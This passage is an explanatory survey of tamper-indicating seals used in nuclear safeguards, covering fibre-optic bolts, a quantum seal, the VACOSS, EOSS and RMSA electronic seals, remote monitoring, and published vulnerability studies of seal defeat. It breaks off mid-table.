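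Much spent fuel eventually moves from ponds to dry casks. Smartt, in *Puck and Puck/SAW Loop Seals*, noted that checking so many sealed casks gives inspectors a heavy workload and exposes them to radiation. For these casks, Littmann, Sironi and colleagues (2015) added a fibre-optic cable to the JCSS design. Inspectors can read the bolt by ultrasound and connect the fibre to a COBRA or an electronic seal. If the bolt or the fibre fails or gives a doubtful reading, they can still rely on the other. The first of these bolts went onto casks at the Ignalina nuclear power plant in Lithuania in June 2014, after a positive vulnerability assessment.

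### Oak Ridge's quantum seal

Some fibre seals send light round their loop continuously and raise an alarm if it fails to arrive. The receiver cannot detect where the light came from, so an intruder who could measure the signal and send in an exact copy could open the loop without setting off the alarm. Seal makers vary the pulses in a secret sequence to prevent this, but in principle the intruder can learn the sequence by measuring the light. A COBRA seal does not have this problem because it carries light only while an inspector is reading it.

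*A tamper-indicating quantum seal* (Williams, Britt and Humble, 2015) describes a seal that uses pairs of entangled photons instead of ordinary light pulses. Photons are the smallest units of light, and an entangled pair has linked properties that neither photon has separately. Here the linked property is polarisation, the direction in which the light vibrates. One photon travels through the fibre around the container, and its partner travels through a reference fibre of the same length inside a protected box. Detectors then test whether the two are still entangled. An unknown quantum state cannot be copied perfectly, so an intruder's substitute photon will not be entangled with the one in the box.

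For the test, the two photons meet at a half-silvered mirror, from which each can leave by either of two exits. The detectors count the pairs with opposite polarisations and calculate

E = P(different exits) − P(same exit),

where each P is the share of all pairs that have opposite polarisations and leave in that way. For the state that the seal sends out, E would ideally be 1. For two photons that are not entangled,

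E = ½ sin 2α sin 2β cos(A − B),

where α and β describe their polarisations and A and B their phases. Sines and cosines never exceed 1, so E cannot exceed ½ whatever light the intruder sends. The seal raises an alarm when its estimate of E falls below a threshold set somewhat above ½.

In a laboratory test with two 20-metre fibres, Williams and colleagues measured an E of about 0.8. Each estimate took 10 seconds and had a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.04. From these figures they calculated that the seal would detect a false signal with a probability above 0.9999 and raise a false alarm in one reading in a billion.

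The claim holds only at the better end of the measured range, where the standard deviation is 0.03 and the gap between 0.5 and 0.8 is ten standard deviations, just enough to meet both targets. At 0.04, the gap is 7.5 standard deviations, and keeping the same detection probability would produce about 8 false alarms in every 100,000 readings, or roughly two every three days. Longer readings would reduce false alarms but give an intruder more time, because each reading would average a brief substitution with genuine light.

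The seal also reacts to changes in the length of the fibre, which makes it harder to reroute the light around an opening. If the two fibres differ in length by more than 0.3 mm, E falls to ½ or less. But fibre also lengthens as it warms. Williams and colleagues used what they called a high estimate of this expansion. By that estimate, a temperature difference of 15 °C between the two 20-metre fibres would make their lengths differ by 0.3 mm. With fibres 1 km long, 0.3 °C would be enough. Williams and colleagues proposed an adjustable reference path to follow slow changes in temperature.

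The team imitated tampering by altering the photons' state with a liquid-crystal plate and by moving a mirror to change the path length, instead of trying to break into the seal. The source produced about 1.2 million photon pairs a second, but any one combination of detectors registered on average no more than 15 of them, partly because simple beam splitters wasted 90% of the pairs. The polarisation also drifted during measurements.

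An advantage of quantum seals over other electronic seals is that they store no secret key to steal, as *Quantum Security for the Physical Layer* (2014) explained. But quantum physics protects only the light in the fibre. The source, the reference fibre and the detectors must still be in a box that shows tampering, and an intruder who got into it undetected could make the seal report anything. The seal also needs constant power, and Williams and colleagues would treat any blackout as a sign of tampering.

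At the end of 2016 the seal was still "advancing toward a prototype stage", according to Gov1's *New nuclear seal of approval emerging*, which draws on an interview with Travis Humble of Oak Ridge. The main obstacle was the light source, which no supplier sold ready-made.

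## Electronic optical seals: VACOSS and EOSS

Metal cap and COBRA seals can be used only once, so if an operator opened a container every week, an inspector would have to come each time to fit a new seal. With an electronic seal, site staff can open and close the loop as often as they need, and an inspector later checks the times the seal recorded. The IAEA has used two main designs, VACOSS from the early 1990s and EOSS, which began to replace it in 2006.

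### VACOSS

The nuclear research centre at Jülich in West Germany developed VACOSS, the variable coding seal system, in the 1970s. *The Application of Electronic Sealing Systems for Nuclear Material Monitoring* (Stein and Kennepohl, 1978) described a small reusable device with a light guide and a memory. A program at the inspectors' office decoded the seal's data and determined when each opening and closing took place.

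The designers made two reading devices. The inspector's device could load a code to switch the seal on and could read out the stored openings. The operator's device only showed whether the seal was working and intact. Staff could use it to spot a failing battery and report it at once, instead of having to explain a dead seal at the next inspection. *VACOSS 3, A versatile and Tamper-Resistant Electronic Sealing System* (Bueker and Arning, 1981) describes a version in which the operator's device could read out the seal's data, but only in encrypted form. An operator could therefore have forwarded the data to the agency without being able to read them.

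Turning the design into a product took most of the 1980s. *The Design and Quality Assurance of the VACOSS Series Production Model* (Richter, Stein and colleagues, 1988) describes a seal with a microprocessor and a lithium battery that lasted more than a year. Inspectors who could not get the lithium battery could use an ordinary 9-volt one, which ran down sooner. The acceptance tests used eight seals. *The Environmental Qualification of the VACOSS-S Seal* (Richter, Stein and colleagues, 1989) reports that the developers held the seal to military standards, but not its reading unit.

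*The New Design of the VACOSS-S/MIVS Interface System* describes a connection between VACOSS and MIVS, a video recording system that Sandia had built for the IAEA. The connection was meant to save more of the inspectors' time by allowing seals to be attached to and removed from material in transit between facilities without an inspector present. When MIVS sent a request, the seal's reading unit read the seal and returned the data. After a trial at Germany's THTR nuclear power plant in 1990, the partners recommended the technique for safeguards.

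By 2006 the IAEA was using about 1,500 VACOSS seals, but the design had aged. According to Sandia's 2013 slides, its memory held only ten events. If each opening and each closing took one entry, a store that staff opened once a week would fill the memory in five weeks, and inspectors might not return for three months. The batteries lasted 18 months, and changing them meant opening the housing, which the seal recorded as tampering. The manufacturer eventually stopped supporting the seal.

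In 1998 the IAEA drew up requirements for a new electronic seal. The agency asked for a memory of 1,000 events, enough for nearly ten years of weekly openings if the seal recorded nothing else. It also wanted loops of up to 100 m, keys of at least 128 bits, and batteries that would last more than two years with one reading a day.

### How EOSS monitors its loop

According to Richter, Rosenstock and colleagues (2004), Germany developed the electronic optical sealing system (EOSS) under its IAEA support programme, and Euratom's inspectorate took part. The IAEA approved EOSS in 2005.

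EOSS sends a short pulse of laser light into one end of a fibre loop and checks whether it comes out at the other. It does this about every 125 milliseconds, twice as often as VACOSS. The loop can be more than 1,000 m long, ten times what the IAEA had asked for. If a pulse fails to arrive, the seal treats the loop as open and records the date and time.

The seal sends a pulse of light through the loop every 125 milliseconds. Someone who unplugged the loop would have to restore the light path within that time to leave no entry in the log, and nobody can open and empty a drum that quickly. An intruder would therefore need a bypass, a second path that keeps carrying the pulses while the real loop is open.

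To bypass the fibre, an intruder has to cut it, which interrupts the light, and then make two joints. A fusion splicer, which melts two fibre ends together, takes several seconds per joint. The IAEA handbook states that there is no known way to splice the fibre between two light pulses.

The fibre makes the job harder still because it is single-mode, with a core so narrow that light can travel along it in only one way. The core is 9 micrometres across, roughly a tenth of the width of a human hair. If two such cores are 5 micrometres out of line, well over half the light is lost at the joint. Multi-mode fibres, which have much wider cores and can work with ordinary light-emitting diodes, tolerate more misalignment.

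An intruder might instead shine light into the receiving end of the loop. The seal therefore also checks for light while its own laser is off and records any it finds as tampering. This check would catch a lamp left on, but not a laser flashing in step with the seal's own pulses. The handbook and Richter do not say whether EOSS secretly varies its pulses to prevent this. They also do not say how much dimming the seal accepts, which matters because someone might bend the fibre to tap its light without cutting it.

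Frequent pulses also create more chances for a false alarm. If a seal lost one pulse in a billion by accident, it would record a false opening about once every four years. A stock of 1,500 such seals would produce about 380 false openings a year, and inspectors would have to investigate each one. Designers could make the seal record an opening only after several missed pulses in a row, but requiring four would give an intruder nearly half a second.

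The fibre loop is long enough to thread through the lids of many containers, so one seal can close them all. This saves seals, but the log then records only that the loop was open, not which lid somebody lifted. An operator who needs one drum also has to open the loop that protects all of them.

### The housing and the keys

An intruder might find it easier to attack the electronics than the fibre, for example by changing the log or building a second seal that sends the reader the expected responses. To prevent both, EOSS uses secret keys to check that commands come from an authorised user and to encrypt and authenticate the data it exchanges with the reader. An intruder without the keys could build an identical box, but the reader would reject its data.

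The EOSS housing has two compartments. The inner one holds the keys and other sensitive electronics, and the outer one holds the batteries and connectors. IAEA staff can change a battery without opening the inner compartment, so battery changes no longer look like tampering the way they did with VACOSS.

Microswitches detect any opening of the electronics housing. A drill could go through the wall without moving a switch, so a foil carrying very fine wire also lines the whole inside of the housing, and a drill bit that passes through it damages the wire. If the seal detects either kind of intrusion, it erases its keys and becomes unusable. Even if an intruder glued the housing back together perfectly, the inspector's reader would find that the seal could not authenticate its data.

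Erasing the keys takes power, so an intruder might try to disconnect the batteries before breaking in. EOSS has a separate emergency battery, with a life of about ten years, that can power the erasure even if the main batteries are flat or missing.

According to Richter, the designers also considered an attack with extreme cold. Some memory chips hold their contents for a long time without power when they are very cold, so in theory an intruder could freeze the seal, short-circuit its battery and read the keys from the memory. EOSS monitors its temperature and erases the keys when it falls very low.

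An accident can have the same effect as an attack. If a forklift cracks the housing and the seal erases its keys, the inspector can no longer verify that the log since the last reading is genuine, and has to measure the contents again. More frequent readings would shorten the period left without a reliable record.

The seal authenticates its data with Triple DES, which relies on a shared secret key, so a thief could steal the agency's copy of the key and forge the seal's messages without touching the seal. In its 1998 requirements, the IAEA had preferred public-key signatures, in which the seal signs data with a private key that nobody else needs to hold. Anyone can check these signatures with the public key, which cannot be used to forge them.

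Sandia assessed the vulnerabilities of EOSS in the late 1990s, according to Haddal, Blair and Finch in *International Nuclear Safeguards and Sandia National Laboratories (SNL)*, but they do not report its findings. The assessment took place several years before the IAEA approved the seal, so it cannot have covered any later design changes.

### A routine opening

Suppose a fuel plant keeps uranium in a locked store, with an EOSS loop through the door handles. On a Tuesday in March, staff need to move four drums to the production line, so the operator declares that the store will be open between 9:00 and 11:00.

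At 9:06 a staff member unplugs the fibre by hand, and the seal logs an opening. The staff take out the drums, close the doors and plug the fibre back in at 10:41, and the seal logs the closing. The seal remains usable because opening the loop, unlike breaching the housing, does not affect the keys.

An inspector arrives in May, connects a laptop to the seal and downloads its data. The software first checks the authentication codes. The inspector should also compare the seal's clock with the correct time, because a two-hour drift would make legitimate openings appear to fall outside their declared times.

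The inspector then compares the log with the operator's declarations. The entries for 9:06 and 10:41 match the declared work. An undeclared four-minute opening of the loop at 2:15 one morning needs an explanation and probably a new measurement of the drums. A declared opening with no log entry should be just as worrying, because either the work never happened or staff got into the store without opening the loop, perhaps through another door or a removable panel.

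EOSS keeps two logs besides the list of openings and closings. The user log records logons, logoffs, new sets of keys and commands that the seal refused. Every logon should match an inspector's visit or an agreed remote reading. If one does not, someone else may have obtained the means to log on. The other log records the state of the seal, including its battery use and its highest and lowest temperatures.

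None of these logs shows what the staff did while the store was open. They might have moved four drums, as they declared, or five. The inspector can count and measure the drums, but a seal is supposed to save that work, so the IAEA combines electronic seals with cameras. Opening the loop can trigger a camera, which then records only the relevant period, so the inspector has far fewer pictures to review. In the example, the inspector would check that the pictures from 9:06 to 10:41 show four drums leaving and none coming back.

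The agency accepts a similar arrangement for casks of spent fuel. The operator's staff load and seal a cask in front of a camera, with the seal connected to the video system. Haddal and colleagues report that a two-day course Sandia taught in Japan on electronic seals, including EOSS, covered how an operator installs them.

### Power and chains of seals

The main power supply is two lithium AA cells. The IAEA handbook gives their working life as two years, in which the seal sends about 500 million pulses, while the Sandia slides give three years. An inspector or technician therefore has to reach every seal regularly to change its batteries. For long deployments, the agency can run a seal from an external supply.

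A single cable can link up to 32 EOSS seals in a chain, which an inspector can read from one connection. The hardware supports cables of up to 1,000 m. A store with 100 sealed containers would need four chains, so the inspector could read all the seals from a few points instead of visiting each container. At a site with high radiation, this could substantially reduce the inspector's dose. The agency can also have the data sent to Vienna.

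The inspector still has to look at the containers, because if an operator slipped the fibre off a lid without disconnecting it, the fibre would still carry every pulse.

### Cost, upkeep and replacement

Assuming an EOSS seal costs $3,000, in line with Corbin's figure for electronic seals in general, and lasts ten years, it costs $75 per check with quarterly visits, five times the earlier estimate for a metal cap seal. But if staff open the container every week, the electronic seal would cost about $6 per opening over ten years, excluding batteries and maintenance, whereas an inspector would have to travel to the site to fit each metal cap seal. Replacing all 1,500 VACOSS seals at $3,000 each would have cost $4.5 million.

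Electronic seals also become obsolete as manufacturers stop making their parts. Sandia and Jülich spent a year studying this problem for EOSS in Germany. In *Lifecycle Study of the Electronic Optical Sealing System (EOSS)*, Smartt, Brotz and colleagues looked at how the seal would serve during reactor operation, the removal of spent fuel after shutdown and the decommissioning of the plant. The project considered changes to the seal's hardware and software and to decommissioning procedures. It was also meant to recommend to the IAEA and Euratom ways to keep the seal reliable and usable over the next decade.

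Germany's decision to give up nuclear power made the question urgent. In *Sealing Systems in German Spent Fuel Storage Facilities*, Aymanns, Rezniczek and colleagues (2017) expected the country to have more than 1,000 casks of spent fuel stored at its reactor sites once it had emptied the last reactors, by the end of 2027. The casks would stay there for several decades, until Germany had a permanent repository. They are about 6 m high, with the seals on the protective plate at the top.

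Replacing a seal at that height takes longer and exposes inspectors and storage staff to more radiation than checking it in place or from a distance. Aymanns and colleagues therefore called for better sealing systems and checks that would reduce these doses. An EOSS seal doesn't need replacing at each check, but its batteries would still need changing. If each of 1,000 casks had one battery-powered EOSS seal, staff would have to change the batteries in about 500 seals a year, or ten a week. An external power supply would remove most of that work but would require running cables to the casks.

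Electronic seals are also unlikely to last as long as the casks. The IAEA began to withdraw VACOSS about 16 years after bringing it into routine use. EOSS had been in service for 13 years when *Future directions for C/S technologies and approaches* (Smartt, 2019) listed it as "being phased out". But the ultrasonic bolts at La Hague still worked after more than 20 years.

Smartt listed two upcoming electronic seals, the Active Optical Loop Seal, which is a fibre seal that inspectors would check wirelessly, and a new seal the IAEA was developing itself. One of the 26 development plans in the IAEA's *D&IS Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023* covered techniques for sealing and for checking containers. By August 2025, the agency had deployed a successor to EOSS, but at only eight facilities.

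The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists the 17 capabilities for which the agency most needs outside support. None is a new seal for stored material, although one is a way to track and monitor transport casks without an inspector present. The agency may see less need for outside help with seals now that inspectors have begun to use the successor.

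## Seals that report by radio and from a distance

An EOSS seal can report remotely over a cable, but a store with hundreds of drums would need a lot of cable. Sandia therefore developed battery-powered seals that monitor a fibre loop and report by radio, first the T-1 and then the Remotely Monitored Sealing Array (RMSA).

### From the loop to Vienna

When somebody cuts the loop of a radio seal, light stops returning through the fibre and the seal's processor writes a message. Schoeneman's *Applications of Next Generation Remote Monitoring System Technologies* explains that seals in the sensor family that includes RMSA add the time and a unique identifier, sign the message with a secret key, store a copy in their own memory and transmit the message at once. The time and identifier stop an intruder from passing off a recorded "all is well" message as a new one.

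A receiver in the building, called the translator, stores a second copy of the message and forwards it to the inspectorate, for example through a virtual private network (an encrypted channel over the public internet). After software at headquarters checks the signature, staff can look at camera pictures, question the operator or send an inspector.

The equipment between the seal and headquarters does not need to be trustworthy, because it has no key to sign a false message. The translator can be an ordinary computer, and the agency's data can travel over the facility's own network, as the IAEA handbook of 2011 explains. An operator who controls that network can delay or block a message but cannot change it.

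Each seal also sends status reports at fixed intervals, typically twice a day. Without these reports, staff at headquarters could not tell an intact seal from a failed one, since neither would transmit anything. The IAEA's data centre in Vienna, which dates from 2007, collects status data from remote equipment every night, so technicians can often correct a fault before the equipment fails.

### When a report does not arrive

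A missing report shows only that a message did not get through. The seal's battery may be flat, a steel pallet may be blocking the signal to the translator, the network may be down, or an intruder may be jamming the radio. If every seal in the building stops reporting at once, the fault is probably in the translator or the link, but an intruder could also unplug the translator to make it look like a fault.

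Headquarters can request the missing message from the seal or the translator, even years later. If the seal supplies an unbroken run of signed reports and none records an opening, the gap was harmless. If one does, the inspectorate learns of the opening late. If the seal is destroyed or its memory is empty, only a visit and perhaps a new measurement can settle the matter.

Signing each message before storing it also limits the damage when an accident makes the seal erase its keys. The seal can no longer sign new messages, but anyone who can check the old signatures can still rely on the earlier messages, including those in the translator.

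The inspectorate has to decide how many missing reports should trigger an alarm. If each seal reports twice a day, an intruder who jams the radio just after a report has about 12 hours before the next is overdue. A store with 250 seals would send 500 reports a day. If 1% were lost at random (an assumed figure), about five would be missing every day, too many to investigate. Waiting for two missing reports in a row would cut false alarms to about one every 20 days but give the intruder about 24 hours.

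More frequent reports would improve both figures. With hourly reports and an alarm after three misses in a row, the same store would have a false alarm about every five and a half months, and the intruder would have at most three hours. In practice, false alarms would be more common than this because lost reports would come in runs, as when a parked pallet blocks every report until someone moves it.

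An RMSA's battery could support hourly reports. Measurements in Sandia National Laboratories' *Far-Field Wireless Energy Harvesting for Increased Safeguards Equipment Battery Life* (2016) imply that the seal draws about 20 microamperes on average at room temperature. Producing, storing and sending one message draws 7 milliamperes for 220 milliseconds, so 24 messages would use about 2% of the charge the seal consumes in a day.

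### The T-1 and RMSA

The T-1 monitors a loop of plastic fibre 1 mm thick, and its electronics can handle loops of 30 m or more. According to Richter, it also monitors movement, high and low temperatures, and any opening of its case. The radio link works in both directions, so the agency can query a seal as well as receive its reports.

RMSA loops can be up to 50 m long. The battery lasts more than five years according to Hymel, and four to five according to Richter. The seal has a clock, a temperature sensor and between 1 and 8 megabits of memory. If a signed message takes 100 bytes (an assumed size), the smallest memory holds 1,250 messages and would fill in less than two years at two messages a day. The largest holds 10,000 and would last nearly 14 years at that rate, but hourly messages would fill it in about 14 months.

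RMSA encrypts with AES, a standard cipher, using a 128-bit shared key. It signs messages with ECDSA, a public-key method, using a 233-bit elliptic curve. In 2010, when Schoeneman wrote, the seals used AES for both purposes, and Sandia was still finishing the add-on processor for public-key signatures.

RMSA's plastic fibre is much thicker than the 9-micrometre core of the EOSS fibre and would probably be easier for an intruder to splice. But according to *The Development and Application of the Remotely Monitored Sealing Array* (2010), the seal sends a coded signal through the loop, so a lamp shining into the far end would not produce the right pattern. *Remotely Monitored Sealing Array Software* describes a program that also measures changes in the fibre signal, which may reveal tampering even if the loop never goes dark.

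An inspector on site can check the seal with a handheld reader that works only at very short range. The reader sends a challenge that the seal can answer only by using its secret key. This confirms that the seal on the drum is the one whose reports reach headquarters.

### Twenty years in a plutonium store

Both seals have been tested mainly at K-Area, a plutonium store at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, where the United States has voluntarily placed some of its surplus plutonium under IAEA safeguards. Seal testing began there in 1996, and in 1999 the site, Sandia and Russia jointly demonstrated monitoring with active seals. The IAEA and the US Department of Energy later authorised the T-1 there, according to *Evolution of the New Breed of TID* (2004). The IAEA's acceptance covered only that facility.

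K-Area paired the radio seals with cameras that record when something in the scene changes. The IAEA and the American authorities each had their own set of cameras. *Implementation of a Dual Containment/Surveillance System utilizing scene-change detection* (2005) reports that the arrangement required a "mind shift" among technicians and operating staff, some of whom had little or no training in nuclear material control. A technician who changes a radio setting or moves a light can create a gap in the safeguards record without touching a drum.

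By 2020 the store's main stacking area had more than 250 RMSAs. Staff replaced 73 of them in one year because of failures or low batteries (Hasty, Butler and colleagues, 2020, *How To Maintain Effective IAEA Safeguards While Reducing Facility Impact*). If the batteries lasted five years and their ages were evenly spread, a stock of 250 would need only about 50 replacements a year.

Most replacements required moving one to seven triple stacks of containers, so seals intended to reduce radiation exposure also caused some. Staff who moved stacks for the annual inspection could receive up to 0.5 millisieverts each time, a tenth of the site's yearly limit.

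Hasty and colleagues proposed sealing only the outer rows, which would eliminate 66 seals and let staff walk up to all the others. At the same failure rate, this would avoid about 19 replacements a year that require moving stacks. The proposal assumes that nobody can reach an inner container without disturbing an outer one. A dead seal in the outer row would also leave both its own container and the ones behind it without cover.

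Even with radio seals, inspectors still had drums measured every year, about 12 with one instrument and 14 with another. Hasty and colleagues proposed measuring eight drums in 2020 and four a year after that. They calculated that, if 3% of the drums were defective, this would give 99% confidence of having found at least one of them by 2024. That figure must include measurements from earlier years, because the 24 drums measured from 2020 to 2024 would give only about 52% confidence, and reaching 99% in a large stock takes about 150. Counting the earlier measurements is valid only if the seals show that nobody has opened those drums since.

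Sandia has tried to make the batteries last longer. One prototype took power from a radio transmitter up to 45 feet (14 m) away, enough to run an RMSA indefinitely. The extra parts on the seal cost less than $100 and the transmitter about $200. However, the seal and transmitter had to face each other with a clear line of sight, which is hard to arrange among stacked drums. The seal still needed batteries, because an intruder could otherwise shut it down by unplugging the transmitter. *Energy Harvesting RMSA Field Test* (2018) describes a trial at K-Area of seals with solar cells.

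### Cameras and shared seals

Opening a seal's loop can trigger a camera, but if the trigger is a simple electrical signal, an intruder can fake it and hide the real event among hundreds of useless pictures. Schoeneman proposed that a door switch or seal send a signed message to a unit attached to the camera, so that the camera takes pictures only if the signature is valid. This does not help if the intruder blocks the message, so the camera should also take pictures at regular intervals. Richter adds that these intervals must be shorter than the least time needed to remove an item, and that inspectors need two pictures to tell which way it moved.

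Several parties may want to rely on the same seal. With a shared secret key, anyone who can check a message can also forge one, so an inspectorate that gave the operator its key could no longer trust the seal. Public-key signatures avoid this because the inspectorate can load the private key into the seal before installation and give the other parties only the public key. The operator must still trust the inspectorate not to keep a copy of the private key and use it to forge a report that the seal was opened. A seal that generated its own private key and never released it would remove this risk.

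Reading the encrypted messages requires the secret AES key. Schoeneman suggests that the inspectorate decrypt the data and pass them to the operator. The operator can check the data only if the signature covers the text before encryption or the operator also receives the encrypted version.

The IAEA also limits the data it gives to states, so that its conclusions remain independent. The head of its safeguards department must approve any arrangement to share remote data. Under a system it introduced in 2009, the agency releases its data for a facility only after the operator or state authority has submitted an encrypted declaration. This makes it harder to write a declaration to fit what the instruments recorded.

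A plutonium store at Sellafield in England is an example of the savings possible from such sharing. Inspectors from the European Commission and the IAEA used to visit every month, mainly to replace seals and review camera pictures. *Use of Electronic Seals and Remote Data Transmission to Increase the Efficiency* (Persson, Ozols and colleagues, 2014) describes a new arrangement, with special covers over the channel locks and both EOSS and COBRA seals on the covers, so that little knowledge is lost if one seal fails.

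Commission staff in Luxembourg check the EOSS seals once a week and forward their status to the IAEA. The operator announces planned work by email well in advance. If a seal's data look wrong, staff review the video and send an inspector only if the video does not settle the question. The two inspectorates initially halved the number of visits. Visits every two months would be too rare to detect a loss of plutonium within the agency's one-month goal, so the weekly remote checks have to meet that goal.

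### Seals that operators handle

Remote data could also let facility operators attach or remove seals without an inspector present. *Application or removal of safeguards seals by facility operators*, a 1990 Sandia paper, considered a sealed shipment of nuclear material. If an electronic seal recorded the date and time of its removal, an inspector might not need to be there when the shipment arrived.

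An operator could exploit this by pretending to unseal an identical empty cask in front of the arrival camera while staff opened the real cask out of sight. The log would show one removal at the declared time, and the video would show a cask being unsealed. To prevent this, the camera has to record the seal's identity in the picture, and only a seal in view should be able to connect to the camera. A short cable can enforce this, but a radio message could come from a cask behind a wall.

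Sweden's planned spent-fuel repository would face this problem on a large scale because shipments would arrive almost daily. Staff at the plant that packs fuel into disposal canisters would seal each transport cask, and other staff would remove the seal at the repository. The rule lets operators do only one of these jobs, so inspectors would still have to do the other. Assuming 200 shipments a year, inspectors would make 200 seal checks a year, about a fifteenth of all the verifications the IAEA carried out worldwide in 2024.

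The Sandia study *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* called for a seal that operators could both apply and remove. With a radio seal, the operator might close the loop in front of a camera, and the seal would send a message signed with a key the operator never holds. Headquarters would check this message before the cask leaves. On arrival, headquarters would check the seal's stored messages and authorise the removal, which another camera would record.

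The seal still could not detect whether its loop passed around the lid, so monitoring would depend heavily on the cameras. Finch, Chernikova and colleagues concluded in *Containment & Surveillance and Canister ID Applied to the Final Disposal* that operators would almost certainly have to attach and remove the cask seals, and that each cask might need two independent seals. They also suggested cameras on the ships or trucks, radiation detectors and location tracking, although tracking spent fuel shipments raises security concerns.

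Smartt (2018), in *Developing Design Criteria for Safeguards Seals for Spent-Fuel Transportation Casks*, pointed out that someone could get around an external seal by cutting through the cask's unsealed end, and proposed designing seals into future casks. The canister inside must also be identifiable after it leaves the cask. Engraving a number on its outside could start corrosion, so researchers have tried placing marks inside the lid. An ultrasonic reader could check these marks in about five minutes.

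### How far remote seals had spread

The IAEA began routine remote monitoring in 1997. By 2010 it had 140 camera systems and 93 radiation monitoring systems connected to Vienna, and it thought the total might double within five years. An undated IAEA article reports more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors and 23,000 seals in use, but some of these devices store their data for inspectors to collect on site.

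Seals have been slower to go remote. In 2013 Richter described wireless networking as "not fully accepted" by the IAEA. In 2021 Ahn, Park and colleagues still judged the agency's existing seals to be of limited use for real-time checks (*Design Requirements of Safeguards Sealing System for Real-Time Verification*). Passive seals, which cannot report, accounted for about 60% of the seals the agency verified that year, if its two published totals are comparable. The roughly 250 RMSAs in K-Area's main stacking area equal only about 1% of the number of seals the agency verified in 2025. The successor to EOSS had reached only eight facilities by August 2025.

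The IAEA likened the monthly cost of a connection to that of a home internet line, so communication costs are not the main obstacle. But each site also needs seals, batteries, maintenance and the state's consent, and some countries require a licence for encryption. The agency therefore decided to analyse the costs and benefits of every proposal. It doubted that remote monitoring was worthwhile at ordinary power reactors in countries that had given it wider rights of access, because it needed fewer routine inspections there.

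## Attempts to defeat seals: the Los Alamos and Argonne studies

Defeating a seal means opening it and then closing or replacing it so that the next check finds nothing wrong. Cutting a seal off doesn't count, because the inspector will notice it is missing. The best-known tests of how hard seals are to defeat are by Roger Johnston, a physicist who ran the Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico from 1992 and later worked with a team of the same name at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. The Los Alamos team, which included an artist, a former car body repairer and an industrial psychologist as well as physicists and technicians, defeated every seal it studied.

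### From 79 seals to 244

*Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals* (Johnston, Garcia and Grace, 1995) covered 79 passive seals, some of them in use or under consideration for nuclear security and arms control. *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* (Johnston and Garcia) extended the work to 94 seals, of which 28 were adhesive tapes, 18 were metal cables and only three were electronic.

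In these tests a well-practised person worked alone, using cheap tools and supplies that anyone can buy and one person can carry. The attacker could also use an ordinary machine shop and any information that manufacturers or users give out freely. Some attacks needed the manual skill of an average artist, but many did not. The team demonstrated 132 successful attacks, between one and three on each seal. The attacks took 4.3 minutes on average, ranging from three seconds to a little over two hours. They cost $56 on average and never more than $750.

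Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002), in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*, described 289 attacks, and again every seal failed. By 2006 the team had developed 393 attacks on 244 designs, whose prices differed by a factor of 10,000. It had also looked at about 200 other seals in less detail, with similar results. Johnston (2006), in *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals*, gave these figures for the fastest attack on each of the 244 designs:

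| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to carry out the attack | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of repeating the attack on another seal of the same design | $0.62 | $0.09 |
| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

The means are far above the medians because a minority of seals took much more time and money to defeat. Even so, one person could defeat most of the designs within about two minutes and all of them within about 30 minutes, according to Johnston's "Tamper-Indicating Seals" (*American Scientist*, 2006).

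The earlier study's average of 4.3 minutes covers all 132 attacks, while the later study's 1.4 minutes covers only the fastest attack on each seal, so the drop doesn't show that the team got faster. The later figure also counts only the time spent at the container (Johnston, 2006, *Vulnerability Assessments of Tamper-Indicating Seals*). An attacker might need days of preparation in a workshop and a great deal of practice beforehand.

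The team's success against every seal is also less informative than it looks. Johnston (2005) argued in *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals* that every seal has many weaknesses, and that an assessment that finds none is worthless and should be redone. A team that follows this rule will keep going until it defeats the seal. The small amount of effort needed is stronger evidence, since for half the designs someone thought of the successful attack within 12 minutes.

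### What a higher price buys

The team found almost no connection between a seal's price and how long it took to defeat, though it had expected expensive seals to hold out longer. The correlation coefficient, which is 1 when two quantities rise together in a perfect straight line and 0 when there is no such trend, was 0.08 in the 94-seal study and 0.10 in the 244-seal study. A coefficient of 0.10 means that price accounted for about 1% of the variation in defeat time. The coefficient for a seal's level of technology was slightly higher, at 0.19.

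On average, each extra dollar in a seal's price added 0.3 seconds to the defeat time. At that rate, a $100 COBRA seal would take about 30 seconds longer to defeat than a $1 metal cap seal. The average covers many designs, so it may not hold for those two. A few expensive seals can also strongly affect a straight-line fit when prices vary so widely.

A higher price does buy other features, such as the dated log of an electronic seal, but the log helps only if the seal detects the opening.

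### The main kinds of attack

Johnston counted at least 105 ways to attack a seal. Most involve repairing the seal, copying it, interfering with its electronics or misleading the people who check it. An attacker can also leave the seal alone and go through the container wall.

Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Breaking and Entering Is Their Business* (1997) reports that the most common method in the 94-seal study was to open the original seal and hide the damage. Some seals can be opened without any damage. As with a reopened metal cap seal, checking the seal's identity will not reveal this kind of attack.

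Counterfeiters replace the seal with a copy, which they make themselves, or with a genuine duplicate obtained from the factory by theft, bribery or trickery. Johnston stressed that a copy usually needs only to look right to the person checking it, which is much easier than reproducing the seal. Comparing the seal with a reference image makes this harder. Used seals are a good source of parts for forgers, and Johnston found that many companies discarded them carelessly. The IAEA avoids part of this problem by taking its used metal cap seals back to Vienna.

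With an electronic seal, an attacker can also target the sensors, power supply, signals, stored data and reader. Johnston found that inspectors relied too heavily on readers and would accept a seal that passed the reader's check even if the seal showed obvious physical signs of tampering. Inspectors could make the same mistake with the FVPS and its handheld reader.

In Johnston's view, attackers defeat seals mostly by fooling people. An attacker may alter the records that inspectors check the seal against, or persuade an insider to apply the wrong seal or leave the lid open. Repeated false alarms can wear down the people who respond to them. Some inspectors also report checks they never made, a practice the US Navy calls "gundecking".

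An attacker may recruit the inspector. Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005), in *Nuclear safeguards and security*, complained that the IAEA did little or no background checking on its employees, including inspectors and the staff who interpret inspection data. They acknowledged that such checks are expensive and unreliable, and that European privacy rules may discourage them.

### How strict the checks were

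The team counted a seal as defeated when the attack reliably fooled the inspection procedure that its users actually followed. If it had no particular user in mind, it applied the manufacturer's recommended procedure or, failing that, one that it judged typical. But it seldom tested whether inspectors would miss the attack, as Johnston's breakdown of the 393 attacks shows:

| Evidence that the attack would succeed | Share | Approximate number |
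|---|---|---|
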